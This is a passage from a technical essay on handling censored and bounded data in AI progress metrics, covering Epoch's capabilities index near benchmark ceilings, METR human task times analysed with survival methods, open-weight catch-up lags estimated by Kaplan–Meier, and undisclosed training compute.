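Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models scored on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. If the same models score 50% on one benchmark and 2% on another, the second must be harder, and a strong model's score on the second then places it relative to weaker models that were run only on the first. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties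 and slopes together, so a model's index value can change when results for other models are added.

Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the index, according to its *FAQ*. When the index began, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

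#### A two-benchmark example

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130 and a hard test a difficulty of 155, both with a slope of 0.15, and scores have a standard error of 2 percentage points. A model with a capability of 150 should score

easy test: σ(0.15 × 20) = 95%
hard test: σ(0.15 × −5) = 32%

Dividing the error in the score by the steepness of the curve at that point, which is slope × score × (1 − score), converts it into an error in capability. This error is 3.0 index points on the easy test and 0.6 on the hard test. Weighting the two estimates by inverse variance gives the hard test 96% of the weight. The easy test has almost no influence because its score is close to the ceiling, and the analyst doesn't have to decide whether to call that score censored.

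Now suppose a much stronger model scores 100% on both tests. A capability of 176 predicts 96% on the hard test, two standard errors below the actual score, so lower values fit poorly. Values of 190, 220 and 300 all predict nearly 100%, so the index can show only that the model's capability is at least about 176. The easy test contributes nothing to that bound. Joining the benchmarks raised the ceiling to that of the hardest test but did not remove it.

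*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described the index as "saturation-proof" because it allows comparisons after individual benchmarks saturate. This works only while harder benchmarks remain unsaturated, and precision declines well before the last of them saturates. In a simplified calculation with Epoch's public code, *A benchmark is a sensor* found that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at an ECI score of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The ± 4 may be too large, because the calculation assumes the same noise at every score and real scores vary less near the top.

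Claude Mythos Preview was already in this position. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that most of these benchmarks were below the model's level. This widened the uncertainty in the model's score.

#### How Epoch handles scores at the ceiling

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Its *Methodology* describes two rules that affect censored records.

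The first is that the fit can't use scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes them to 0.001 and 0.999. The fit then treats a perfect score as a measurement of 0.999 instead of a lower bound. Because a model of almost unlimited capability should score above 0.999, the recorded score counts slightly against very high capabilities. For the hard test above, with noise of 10 percentage points at mid-scale, the likelihood of a perfect score after this change peaks at a capability of about 185 and is nearly 80 times lower at 220. If the score were properly censored, 220 would be as plausible as 185. The effect is small when a model has informative scores on other tests, but it could matter for a model that has saturated nearly all of them.

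The second rule limits that danger. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model at the ceiling of every test gets no index value. This is better than inventing a value, but anyone who fits a trend to the published values loses the strongest models first, which biases the trend downward. An analyst should add such a model back as a lower bound, based on the hardest test it has saturated.

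Faulty questions, like those in MMLU, can produce a misleadingly exact value. Suppose they limit a perfect model to 93% on the easy test. If we assume the curve levels off at 100%, that score implies a capability of 147, even if the true value is 190. Setting the top of the curve at 93% fixes this by making the score a lower bound.

When almost every model scores near zero on a new, hard benchmark, the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve and only weakly determine the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues thought their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A strong model's index value may then depend on the one benchmark whose difficulty is least certain, and may shift when other models catch up and their scores determine that difficulty more precisely.

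The index also relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. If the only unsaturated benchmarks are in mathematics, the index rates a coding specialist by its mathematics scores. Results on longer software tasks are better evidence for a bound on a software time horizon than a high score on a harder test of something else.

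## Human task times that were cut short or never observed

Some of the human task times used to calculate a time horizon are right-censored because people stop before they finish. METR excludes these attempts and uses only successful ones, or an expert's estimate when it has no reliable successes.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks typically have about four human attempts each. About 66 of the 228 tasks (29%) have an expert's value, including most of the longest ones. In the suite METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times.

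Even those five measured times may not be completion times. The suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, and Kwa and colleagues gave every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours. METR had asked people to get the best score they could on these tasks, so it used the average score after seven to nine hours as the pass mark. The original suite had six RE-Bench tasks and six long tasks with measured times, so in both suites the measured long tasks are probably the RE-Bench tasks. If so, METR has no ordinary completion time for any task of eight hours or more.

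Failures are also more common on longer tasks. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at METR's very short tasks, but only about 62% of attempts at HCAST tasks were usable successes.

### Three people who finish and two who stop

Suppose five professionals attempt a task. Three finish after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two stop at 8 hours without a solution. The successful times average 3 hours, and their geometric mean, which METR would use, is 2.9 hours. That estimate looks too short for a task on which two of the five needed more than 8 hours.

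Survival analysis uses all five attempts. The simplest version assumes that people finish at a constant rate of λ per hour. A finish at time t then contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and a stop at time t contributes e^(−λt), the probability of still being at work. The product for the five attempts is

λ³ e^(−25λ)

where 25 is the total number of hours worked. This is largest at λ = 3/25, so the estimated mean completion time is 25/3 = 8.3 hours.

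The 8.3 hours is an arithmetic mean, which the slowest people raise, so it isn't directly comparable with METR's 2.9 hours. The table gives all three kinds of average, in hours. The log-normal fit assumes that the logarithms of completion times are normally distributed.

| Treatment | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Stops entered as finishes at 8 hours | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
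| Log-normal survival fit | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Exponential survival fit (constant rate) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 8.3 |

The survival fits raise the task's estimated length, using METR's kind of average, by a factor of 1.6 or 1.9, depending on the distribution. Five attempts are too few to show which distribution is right. The exponential distribution implies that someone who has worked for 8 hours is no closer to finishing than someone who has just started, which is implausible for most programming tasks. The median can be found without assuming a distribution, because three of the five people had finished by 4 hours, but this would not be possible if most of them had stopped early.

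About four attempts per task are too few to estimate the spread between people for each task separately, so an analyst has to use one spread for all tasks. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the natural logarithms of individual times have a standard deviation of 0.78, which puts 80% of single attempts within about a factor of three of the task's true length. With that spread, the log-normal fit gives 5.3 hours. But METR estimated the spread from successful attempts, which leave out many of the slowest people, so the real spread is probably larger. A spread of 1.2 would give 6.1 hours.

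### Why the person stopped

Like censored regression, these survival fits assume non-informative censoring, an assumption that giving up often violates. Kwa and colleagues say that METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. Someone who sees no way forward after eight hours probably needs much longer than someone whose time ran out at that point, so the fit would still underestimate the task's length.

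The error can also go the other way, because someone who quits out of boredom may have been close to a solution. Reviewers saw people quit tasks that seemed within their abilities. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on human failures because people had too little incentive to finish long tasks.

METR gave a different reason in January for leaving failed attempts out: people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. It acknowledged that survival analysis would lengthen the measured times. For attempts that ended early, this is a weak reason to drop them. An interruption unrelated to the task is non-informative, which is the case that survival analysis handles best. Dropping interrupted attempts causes bias even then, because slow people have more time in which something can interrupt them. Suppose people finish at a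 constant rate, with a true mean of T hours, and unrelated interruptions occur at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The successful attempts then average

T / (1 + 0.1T)

A 1-hour task appears to take 55 minutes, a 4-hour task 2.9 hours, and a 16-hour task 6.2 hours. The apparent time is 9% too short for the 1-hour task and 62% too short for the 16-hour task.

METR's reason is stronger for wrong submissions. Suppose the two people who stopped at 8 hours had each submitted a wrong solution after 1 hour instead. Treating these attempts as censored at 1 hour gives (9 + 2)/3 = 3.7 hours. This assumes that both would otherwise have kept working and finished at the same rate as everyone else, but they thought they were done. One might have needed ten more minutes to fix a formatting slip, and the other might have misunderstood the problem and never solved it.

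An analyst can instead treat a wrong submission as a separate outcome, known in survival analysis as a competing risk. The analyst would then report that, in the example, 60% of people solve the task and those who do take 3 hours on average. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human failures in roughly this way, as a measure of human reliability, and argues for comparing AI models with that reliability instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. That comparison answers a different question from METR's. Both uses require data on how long each attempt lasted and how it ended (success, wrong submission, giving up, time limit or technical fault).

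### Tasks that nobody finished

If everyone stops before finishing a task, the survival fit has no finite answer, just as for a model that passes every task, so METR uses an expert's estimate. For tasks with both an expert's estimate and successful attempts, METR found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time (a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural logarithms). That check can't cover tasks that nobody finished, which may be the hardest to estimate.

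Failed attempts still help show how long such a task takes. Suppose an expert estimates 10 hours and three people each stopped after 8 without finishing. If the estimate is right, and people vary by the 0.78 above, the chance that all three would need more than 8 hours is 23%. If the true length is 22 hours, the chance is 74%. Weighing this against the expert's likely error makes about 22 hours the most probable length. The calculation assumes that the expert hadn't already allowed for the failures and that the stops were non-informative, so 22 hours is too long if the three people stopped out of boredom.

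### When an error in human times changes the doubling time

Suppose the correct length t* of a task is related to its recorded length t by

t* = c × t^b

The factor c multiplies every task's length by the same amount. If the exponent b is above 1, the correction is proportionally larger for longer tasks. With lengths in hours, c = 1.4 and b = 1.1, a 1-hour task becomes 1.4 hours and a 16-hour task becomes 29.6 hours.

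METR's logistic curve depends on a task's length only through β(ln h − ln t). Writing t in terms of t* turns this into

(β/b) × ( ln(c h^b) − ln t* )

This is the same type of curve, with a horizon of c h^b and a steepness of β/b. It fits the passes and failures exactly as well as before. Now let the recorded horizons follow a trend with doubling time D, so that log₂ h = a + x/D for release date x. The corrected horizons follow

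log₂ h* = log₂ c + ba + (b/D)x

The factor c affects only the level, not the doubling time. The exponent b changes the doubling time from D to D/b, so b = 1.1 shortens it from 4.0 months to 3.6.

Several disputes about human times are mainly about the constant factor c. METR notes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Kwa and colleagues found a much larger difference on issues from METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Using maintainers' times as the reference would lower every horizon by two to four doublings. If the ratio is the same for short and long tasks, this would not change the doubling time.

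The level of the horizons still affects forecasts of when a model will reach a given horizon, but less than the doubling time does. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving all horizons would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

To find b, the analyst compares the corrections at the two ends of the scale. If the longest tasks need R times the correction of the shortest, and the recorded lengths span a factor of M, then

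b = 1 + ln R / ln M

The table shows the result for a recorded doubling time of 4.0 months. METR's original suite spans a factor of about 10,000. The horizons in the series since 2024, from GPT-4o's 6 minutes to Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, span a factor of 160.

| R | Corrected doubling time, M = 10,000 | Corrected doubling time, M = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 months | 4.6 months |
| 1.5 | 3.8 months | 3.7 months |
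| 2 | 3.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 3.6 months | 3.3 months |

METR argued in January that errors related to task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because its suite covers a wide range of task lengths. This argument is good for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the shorter series since 2024.

Kwa and colleagues found a case where such errors probably did change a trend. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, they used annotators' estimates of human time and obtained a doubling time of about 70 days. METR's own tasks gave 104 days for models from 2024. The annotators had underestimated the easiest tasks the most, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and made growth look too fast. If this explained the whole gap, b would be 70/104, or 0.67. Two tasks whose estimated lengths differ by a factor of four would then actually differ by a factor of 2.5.

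### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to test how much these problems matter. The reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the guesswork in task times where nobody had succeeded, and carried the resulting uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times.

Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

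Errors mostly in c would produce this pattern. A change of less than 10% in the doubling time corresponds to a b between about 0.91 and 1.11. Even if counting failures raised the weakest model's horizon by 28% and the strongest model's by 47%, b would be only 1.03 over a 160-fold range. The factor of 2.3 is close to the factor of 2.2 implied by METR's own standard deviation of 0.78. An error of that size would arise if METR's testers were all about one standard deviation faster or slower than the typical professional.

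Random errors in individual tasks don't follow the formula with c and b, and correcting for them *lowers* the strongest models' horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR's simulation-based adjustment, described earlier, lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by very roughly 30%. If the two corrections act independently, they nearly cancel for these models, and the resulting horizons are between 10% lower and 3% higher.

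METR found little effect of this noise on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so the older models would keep their increase. In the twelve-model series since 2024, lowering the last four horizons by 30% would lengthen the doubling time from 99 to 109 days. METR didn't model the failed attempts in its March note, so the note's figures include only the downward correction. In the same note, METR checked for gross overestimates by cutting every task length above eight hours to eight. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%, so inflated lengths for the longest tasks can't account for most of the growth.

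Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler names but that the reanalysis couldn't test. METR did try to match people to suitable tasks. If those on the hardest tasks worked twice as fast as those on the easiest, R would be 2, and a recorded doubling time of 4.0 months since 2024 would really be 3.5. That is a larger change than any in the reanalysis. Testing for this bias would require data on who attempted which tasks. Some people would also need to have attempted both easy and hard tasks, so that an analyst could estimate each person's speed and each task's length together. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

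Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in the expert values for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Such an error affects only the upper end of the scale, so a single exponent b doesn't describe it well. If correcting the long tasks doubled the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos and left the other ten unchanged, the doubling time since 2024 would fall from 99 to 90 days. If the correction halved those two horizons instead, the doubling time would rise to 111 days. The tasks that METR added in November 2026 may make the trend depend more on expert values, since Newsroom America describes their much longer human times as estimates.

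## Durations that have not yet ended: catch-up lags, release gaps and benchmark lifetimes

The survival methods that handle people who stop before finishing a task also apply to calendar durations. The catch-up lag, the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it, has not yet ended for most of the recent closed models.

Leaving out closed models that open-weight models have not yet matched makes the average lag look too short, because short lags are more likely to have ended when data collection stops. Suppose developers release two closed models every month, and open-weight models match one of them after 4 months and the other after 12. The average lag is 8 months. After one year, an analyst finds nine completed lags of 4 months and one of 12, which average 4.8 months. After two years, the completed lags average 7.1 months, still below the true 8-month average.

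### A Kaplan–Meier estimate for eight lags

Suppose that, of eight closed models, five have completed catch-up lags of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 12 months, and three have lags still running at 4, 7 and 10 months. The median of the completed lags is 6 months. Treating the running lags as if they had ended today raises the median only to 6.5 months.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the share of closed models that remain unmatched t months after release. S starts at 1 and changes only when a lag ends. At each of those times the analyst multiplies it by

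1 − (lags ending) / (lags at risk)

where a lag is at risk if it has lasted at least that long.

| Month | Lags at risk | Lags ending | Factor | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.583 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.389 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lag that has been running for 4 months is included in the number at risk at month 3 but not at month 5, so that number falls from 8 to 6 after a single match. The estimated median is 8 months, the first time at which S is 0.5 or below.

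The zero in the last row is based on one model, so it doesn't show that every closed model is matched within a year. If that 12-month lag were still running, S would stay at 0.389. The median would still be 8 months, but the analyst couldn't calculate a mean without an assumption about longer lags.

Eight lags also give little precision. Greenwood's formula for the standard error of S is

S × √( Σ d / (n(n − d)) )

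where d is the number of lags ending at each time so far and n the number at risk. In month 8 this gives 0.20, about half of S itself. The 95% interval for the median runs from 5 months to at least 12.

### Forward and backward lags

These eight lags are forward lags, meaning the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a given closed one. Most published figures are backward lags, which measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A backward lag is always complete because both dates are in the past.

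The two are equal only if the gap is steady. Let b be today's backward lag, and suppose it grows by g months per month. When an open-weight model matches today's best closed model after f months, the backward lag on that day is f. It is also b + gf, so

f = b / (1 − g)

If the backward lag is 6 months and stays constant, the forward lag is also 6 months. If the backward lag grows by a quarter of a month per month, the forward lag is 8 months, and if it shrinks at that rate, the forward lag is 4.8 months. If it grows by a full month per month (g = 1), open-weight progress has stopped and open-weight models never catch up.

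A backward lag also grows between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The release-day lags of older models, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, are comparable with the 64 days but not the 93.

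The 64 days may not be a completed forward lag either. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi's score. If Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Kimi, no open-weight model had matched it by 3 December, so its lag was at least 93 days.

Extrapolating a backward lag is risky. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a straight line through the shrinking lag on another Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the line very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was three months behind on Raschka's measure.

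### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of paired bootstrap samples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

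The looser rule avoids treating a tiny difference in a noisy score as a real gap. But it also shortens lags when scores are less precise, since a model with a wide interval can tie with a much stronger one. The six-month figure seems better for comparison with other studies, most of which use scores without accounting for their uncertainty.

Epoch AI's published scores can also be used to calculate forward lags for individual closed models. The table uses point estimates and stops on 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch AI's analysis.

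| Closed model | Release date | Score | First open-weight model above it | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | none | at least 191 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | none | at least 112 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | none | at least 35 days |

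Both completed lags are over eight months, well above the six-month backward average. Much of the difference comes from the choice of start date. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, GPT-5 was 256 days old, but closed models had been ahead of Kimi's score for only 153 days, since Gemini 3 Pro's release. Averaging all five rows as if every lag had ended would give 176 days, but three of the five lags are already longer than that.

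Even the lower bounds are valid only if no match has gone unnoticed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April, had no index score in Epoch AI's data. If it was as good as Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro's catch-up lag ended after 157 days. The safe entry for that lag is therefore "at least 157 days" until someone tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro on enough benchmarks.

An earlier estimate shows what happens when unmatched models drop out. In October 2025 Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. It averaged the horizontal distance between the open and closed lines on its chart over the scores that both lines had reached. Scores that only closed models had reached contributed nothing. On point estimates, o3's score was one of these, and it had gone unmatched for about 6.5 months by then. Part of the apparent rise from about three months to four may therefore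 come from the change of method. (Missing scores for some new open-weight models pushed the other way, by making the latest gap look larger than it was.)

Epoch AI found that Chinese models' backward lag behind US models had averaged 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It counted scores within one index point as equal. No Chinese model had surpassed o3 when Epoch AI published this figure, so the forward lag for o3 had not yet ended. That lag ended after 286 days with Kimi K2.5. Under the one-point rule, it ended within 229 days, because DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 0.8 points below o3 in the May data.

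The Chinese and open-weight lags are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading US models are closed. Among open-weight models, the US is behind China. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had a backward lag of 177 days, according to Raschka, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The choice of benchmark changes these figures as much as the method does. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. It measured the lag from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. The lag was 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training more heavily towards public benchmarks. Some of the difference could also arise because testers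 protect private questions by using outside hosting companies, which sometimes run open-weight models badly.

The study marks unmatched thresholds as pending and leaves them out of its trend. It plots each completed lag at the release date of the open-weight model, and argues that this makes the current figure comparable with older ones. That is right for lags that end today. But if open-weight models stopped crossing new thresholds, the chart would gain no more points, while Epoch AI's daily lag would rise by a day every day. Someone watching for a widening gap should therefore look at the pending thresholds too.

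Recent estimates for particular skills are mostly longer than four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its first public analysis of the lag in cyber capabilities, put it at 4 to 7 months. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like a closed model from February on narrow tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer exercises. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. All of these are backward lags between public models, so they don't measure the gap to companies' internal models.

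### Release gaps and benchmark lifetimes

A release gap is the time between one record-setting model and the next. Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the 17 leaders after it, up to June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks. The last of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, was still leading when the data ended, so its lead is right-censored. It took the top on 23 April and passed seven weeks on 11 June. In data ending after that date, its lead is longer than the median however long it eventually lasts, so censoring affects only the mean.

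Averaging lead lengths over days gives a different answer from averaging them over models, because longer leads cover more days. GPT-4's lead is only one of 18, but a random day between March 2023 and the end of June 2026 has a 29% chance of falling within it. Epoch AI's open-weight lags are also averages over days, so a long wait between open-weight releases has a large influence on them.

A benchmark's lifetime runs from its launch until it can no longer separate the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, has a completed lifetime of about 14 months. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

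Averaging this lifetime with those of other famous saturated benchmarks would give too short a figure, as with catch-up lags, because the sample would contain only completed lifetimes. A sound dataset includes every benchmark launched in a given period and records the unsaturated ones as still running. It also uses one definition of saturation, such as a score of 90%, because owners choose when to declare their benchmarks saturated.

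### Crossings seen only at a release or test date

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 70% when researchers test models in month 10 and 97% when they test again in month 14. The lifetime up to a score of 90% is then interval-censored between 10 and 14 months. Its contribution to the likelihood is

S(10) − S(14)

the probability that the crossing falls in that interval. An analyst who enters 14 months instead overstates the lifetime by about two months on average if crossings are equally likely throughout the interval.

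Whether a threshold crossing is interval-censored depends on which event the analyst wants to date. The release of a model that scores 90% has an exact date, provided every important model gets tested. But developers may have had that capability before the release, so the release date is only an upper limit on when they first had it.

Both the start and the end of a catch-up lag can be uncertain. If a closed model crossed a threshold between months 0 and 2, and an open-weight model crossed it between months 6 and 9, the lag is between 4 and 9 months. Using midpoints is reasonable when the intervals are short compared with the lags. For wider intervals, Bruce Turnbull's 1976 extension of Kaplan–Meier finds the survival curve that makes the observed intervals most probable.

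A single open-weight release can also end several lags at once. Kimi K2.6 passed both GPT-5 and the slightly stronger GPT-5 Pro on the same day, ending lags of 256 and 195 days. These lags aren't independent evidence of how fast open-weight developers catch up, so a bootstrap should resample open-weight releases, each with all the lags it ends. *How far behind are open models?* partly addresses this by counting each pair of models only once per benchmark.

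### When testing stops for a reason

Kaplan–Meier assumes non-informative censoring, which is usually reasonable when observation stops only because the dataset ends. The assumption fails if researchers abandon a benchmark because every model scores near zero. Such a benchmark would probably have taken a long time to saturate, so the estimated lifetimes will be too short. The estimates will be too long if researchers instead abandon benchmarks that the next model will obviously saturate.

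An analyst can estimate how much this could matter by calculating the median at the two extremes. If the three unfinished lags in the eight-lag example had all ended just after the last observation, the median would be 6.5 months. If they never ended, it would be 10 months, halfway between the fourth and fifth lags. Without knowing why observation stopped, the analyst can conclude only that the median lies in that range. Testing a current model on the abandoned benchmark would often settle the matter with little effort.

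### Comparing groups with duration regression

Kaplan–Meier assumes that all the lags come from one distribution, which is a problem if lags are changing over time. Suppose that in the same example the closed models from 2024 had lags of 3, 5, 8 and 12 months, all completed, while the models from 2025 had one completed lag of 6 months and the three still running at 4, 7 and 10 months. The completed lags average 7 months for 2024 and 6 for 2025, which makes it look as if open-weight developers had become slightly faster.

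If the matching rate is constant within each year, the estimated mean lag is the total months of waiting divided by the number of matches, as with the human task times. This gives 28/4 = 7 months for 2024 and 27/1 = 27 months for 2025, so the direction of the change reverses. But one match is far too few to establish a slowdown. The log-likelihood with separate rates is only 0.9 higher than with a common rate, whereas 95% confidence requires a difference of 1.92.

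Cox regression makes such comparisons without assuming a constant rate. It describes the hazard, the rate at which lags that have lasted t months come to an end, as

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(γx)

where x could be the release year, or 1 for a private test and 0 for a public one. The baseline h₀ can have any shape. At each match, the method compares the model that was matched with all those still waiting, so running lags contribute for as long as they are under observation. Suppose private tests have a hazard ratio e^γ of 0.5. If 58% of lags on public tests are still running after six months, the share on private tests is √0.58, or 76%. The method assumes that this ratio is the same at every duration.

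An accelerated-failure-time regression describes the duration T directly:

ln T = a + γx + σε

In this model, e^γ multiplies the length of the lag. The midpoints of the private and public ranges in *How far behind are open models?* are 9 and 5 months, a factor of 1.8. If ε is normally distributed, the model is the same censored regression used to fit a trend through time horizons, with log lag in place of log horizon. It can predict lags longer than any yet completed, but those predictions depend on the assumed distribution. It is probably the more useful of the two models for catch-up lags, since "80% longer" is easier to interpret than a hazard ratio.

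Variables that might explain a benchmark's lifetime include the best score at launch and whether the questions are private. Another is how steeply scores rise with general capability, since Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep rise will probably saturate quickly. But analysts often can't estimate the steepness until models' scores have already risen. The estimate then partly reflects the lifetime it is meant to explain, so the regression should include only what was known at launch. The regression also needs enough completed cases. A common rule of thumb is about ten per explanatory variable, so the five completed lags in the example are too few even for one.

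## Undisclosed compute, unreleased models and late entries

Catch-up lags and release gaps come from lists of released models. These lists contain only what developers publish and what their maintainers have found, so they are least complete on what developers prefer to keep private. This includes training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and models that a company keeps for its own use.

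### Training compute in Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's public database covers 3,731 models and gives training compute for 1,429 of them (38%). If a developer doesn't state a total, Epoch AI calculates one when it can. It could calculate the total for Llama 2 70B in two ways. Multiplying 1.72 million chip-hours by the chips' speed and a utilisation rate of 40% gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying six operations by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text gives 8.4 × 10²³. Meta had published all of these inputs except the utilisation rate. Developers of leading models rarely publish that much today.

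Epoch AI labels its records by how uncertain they are. "Confident" values are accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the levels have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. On a base-10 log scale, they correspond to standard deviations of 0.29, 0.61 and 0.90, which an analyst can use as each record's measurement error in a censored regression. (A single label covers compute, parameter count and dataset size and describes the most uncertain of them, so a compute figure can be better than its label.)

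Some speculative values come from developers who said only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Those records are interval-censored, and the factor of 30 is a rough substitute for the interval.

The compute field is blank when there is too little public information for an estimate. Epoch AI's chart tool plots only models with a compute value, so a trend read off the chart leaves out the other 62%. A separate flag marks 521 models as possibly trained with at least 10²³ operations. Some may have used less, so an analyst shouldn't code the flag as a lower bound.

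### What "under 10²⁶" adds

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

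For a model known to be among those covered, this is a left-censored record. If an analyst's earlier estimate has base-10 logarithm μ and standard deviation σ, the usual likelihood factor for an upper bound becomes

Φ( (26 − μ) / σ )

Suppose the earlier estimate was 3 × 10²⁶, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov's guess for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series. The table shows the effect of the bound at each of Epoch AI's confidence levels. The last column is the average, calculated on the log scale, of the part of the distribution below 10²⁶.

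| Confidence in 3 × 10²⁶ | Chance of a value under 10²⁶ | Estimate given the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 5% | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 22% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Speculative | 30% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate falls further if it was less certain to begin with. Entering 10²⁶ would repeat the naive treatment and leave the value too high.

Anthropic didn't say which models "most" covers, which makes the record harder to use. Nesov points out that the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could all be above 10²⁶ without contradicting the statement. An analyst can instead apply the bound to the group. Suppose ten models each have a "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10²⁶, which leaves a 22% chance that any one of them is really below 10²⁶. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least six are below 10²⁶ is about 1%, so the statement is strong evidence that the estimates were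 too high. If all ten share the same error, perhaps because the analyst used one method for all of them, the chance is still 22%. Real estimates are probably closer to the second case.

Revising a model's compute downward can change estimates that relied on the old value. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, meaning that the same compute achieves what would have taken 3.5 times as much a year earlier. Suppose an analyst finds this rate for two Claude models released two years apart, then learns that the later one used a quarter of the compute assumed. The gain from algorithms over the two years must then be 3.5² × 4 = 49 times instead of about 12, which is 7 times a year. If the analyst had overstated both models' compute by the same factor, the rate wouldn't change. The estimates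 of algorithmic efficiency by Ho and colleagues are open to the same kind of error.

### Why silence is informative

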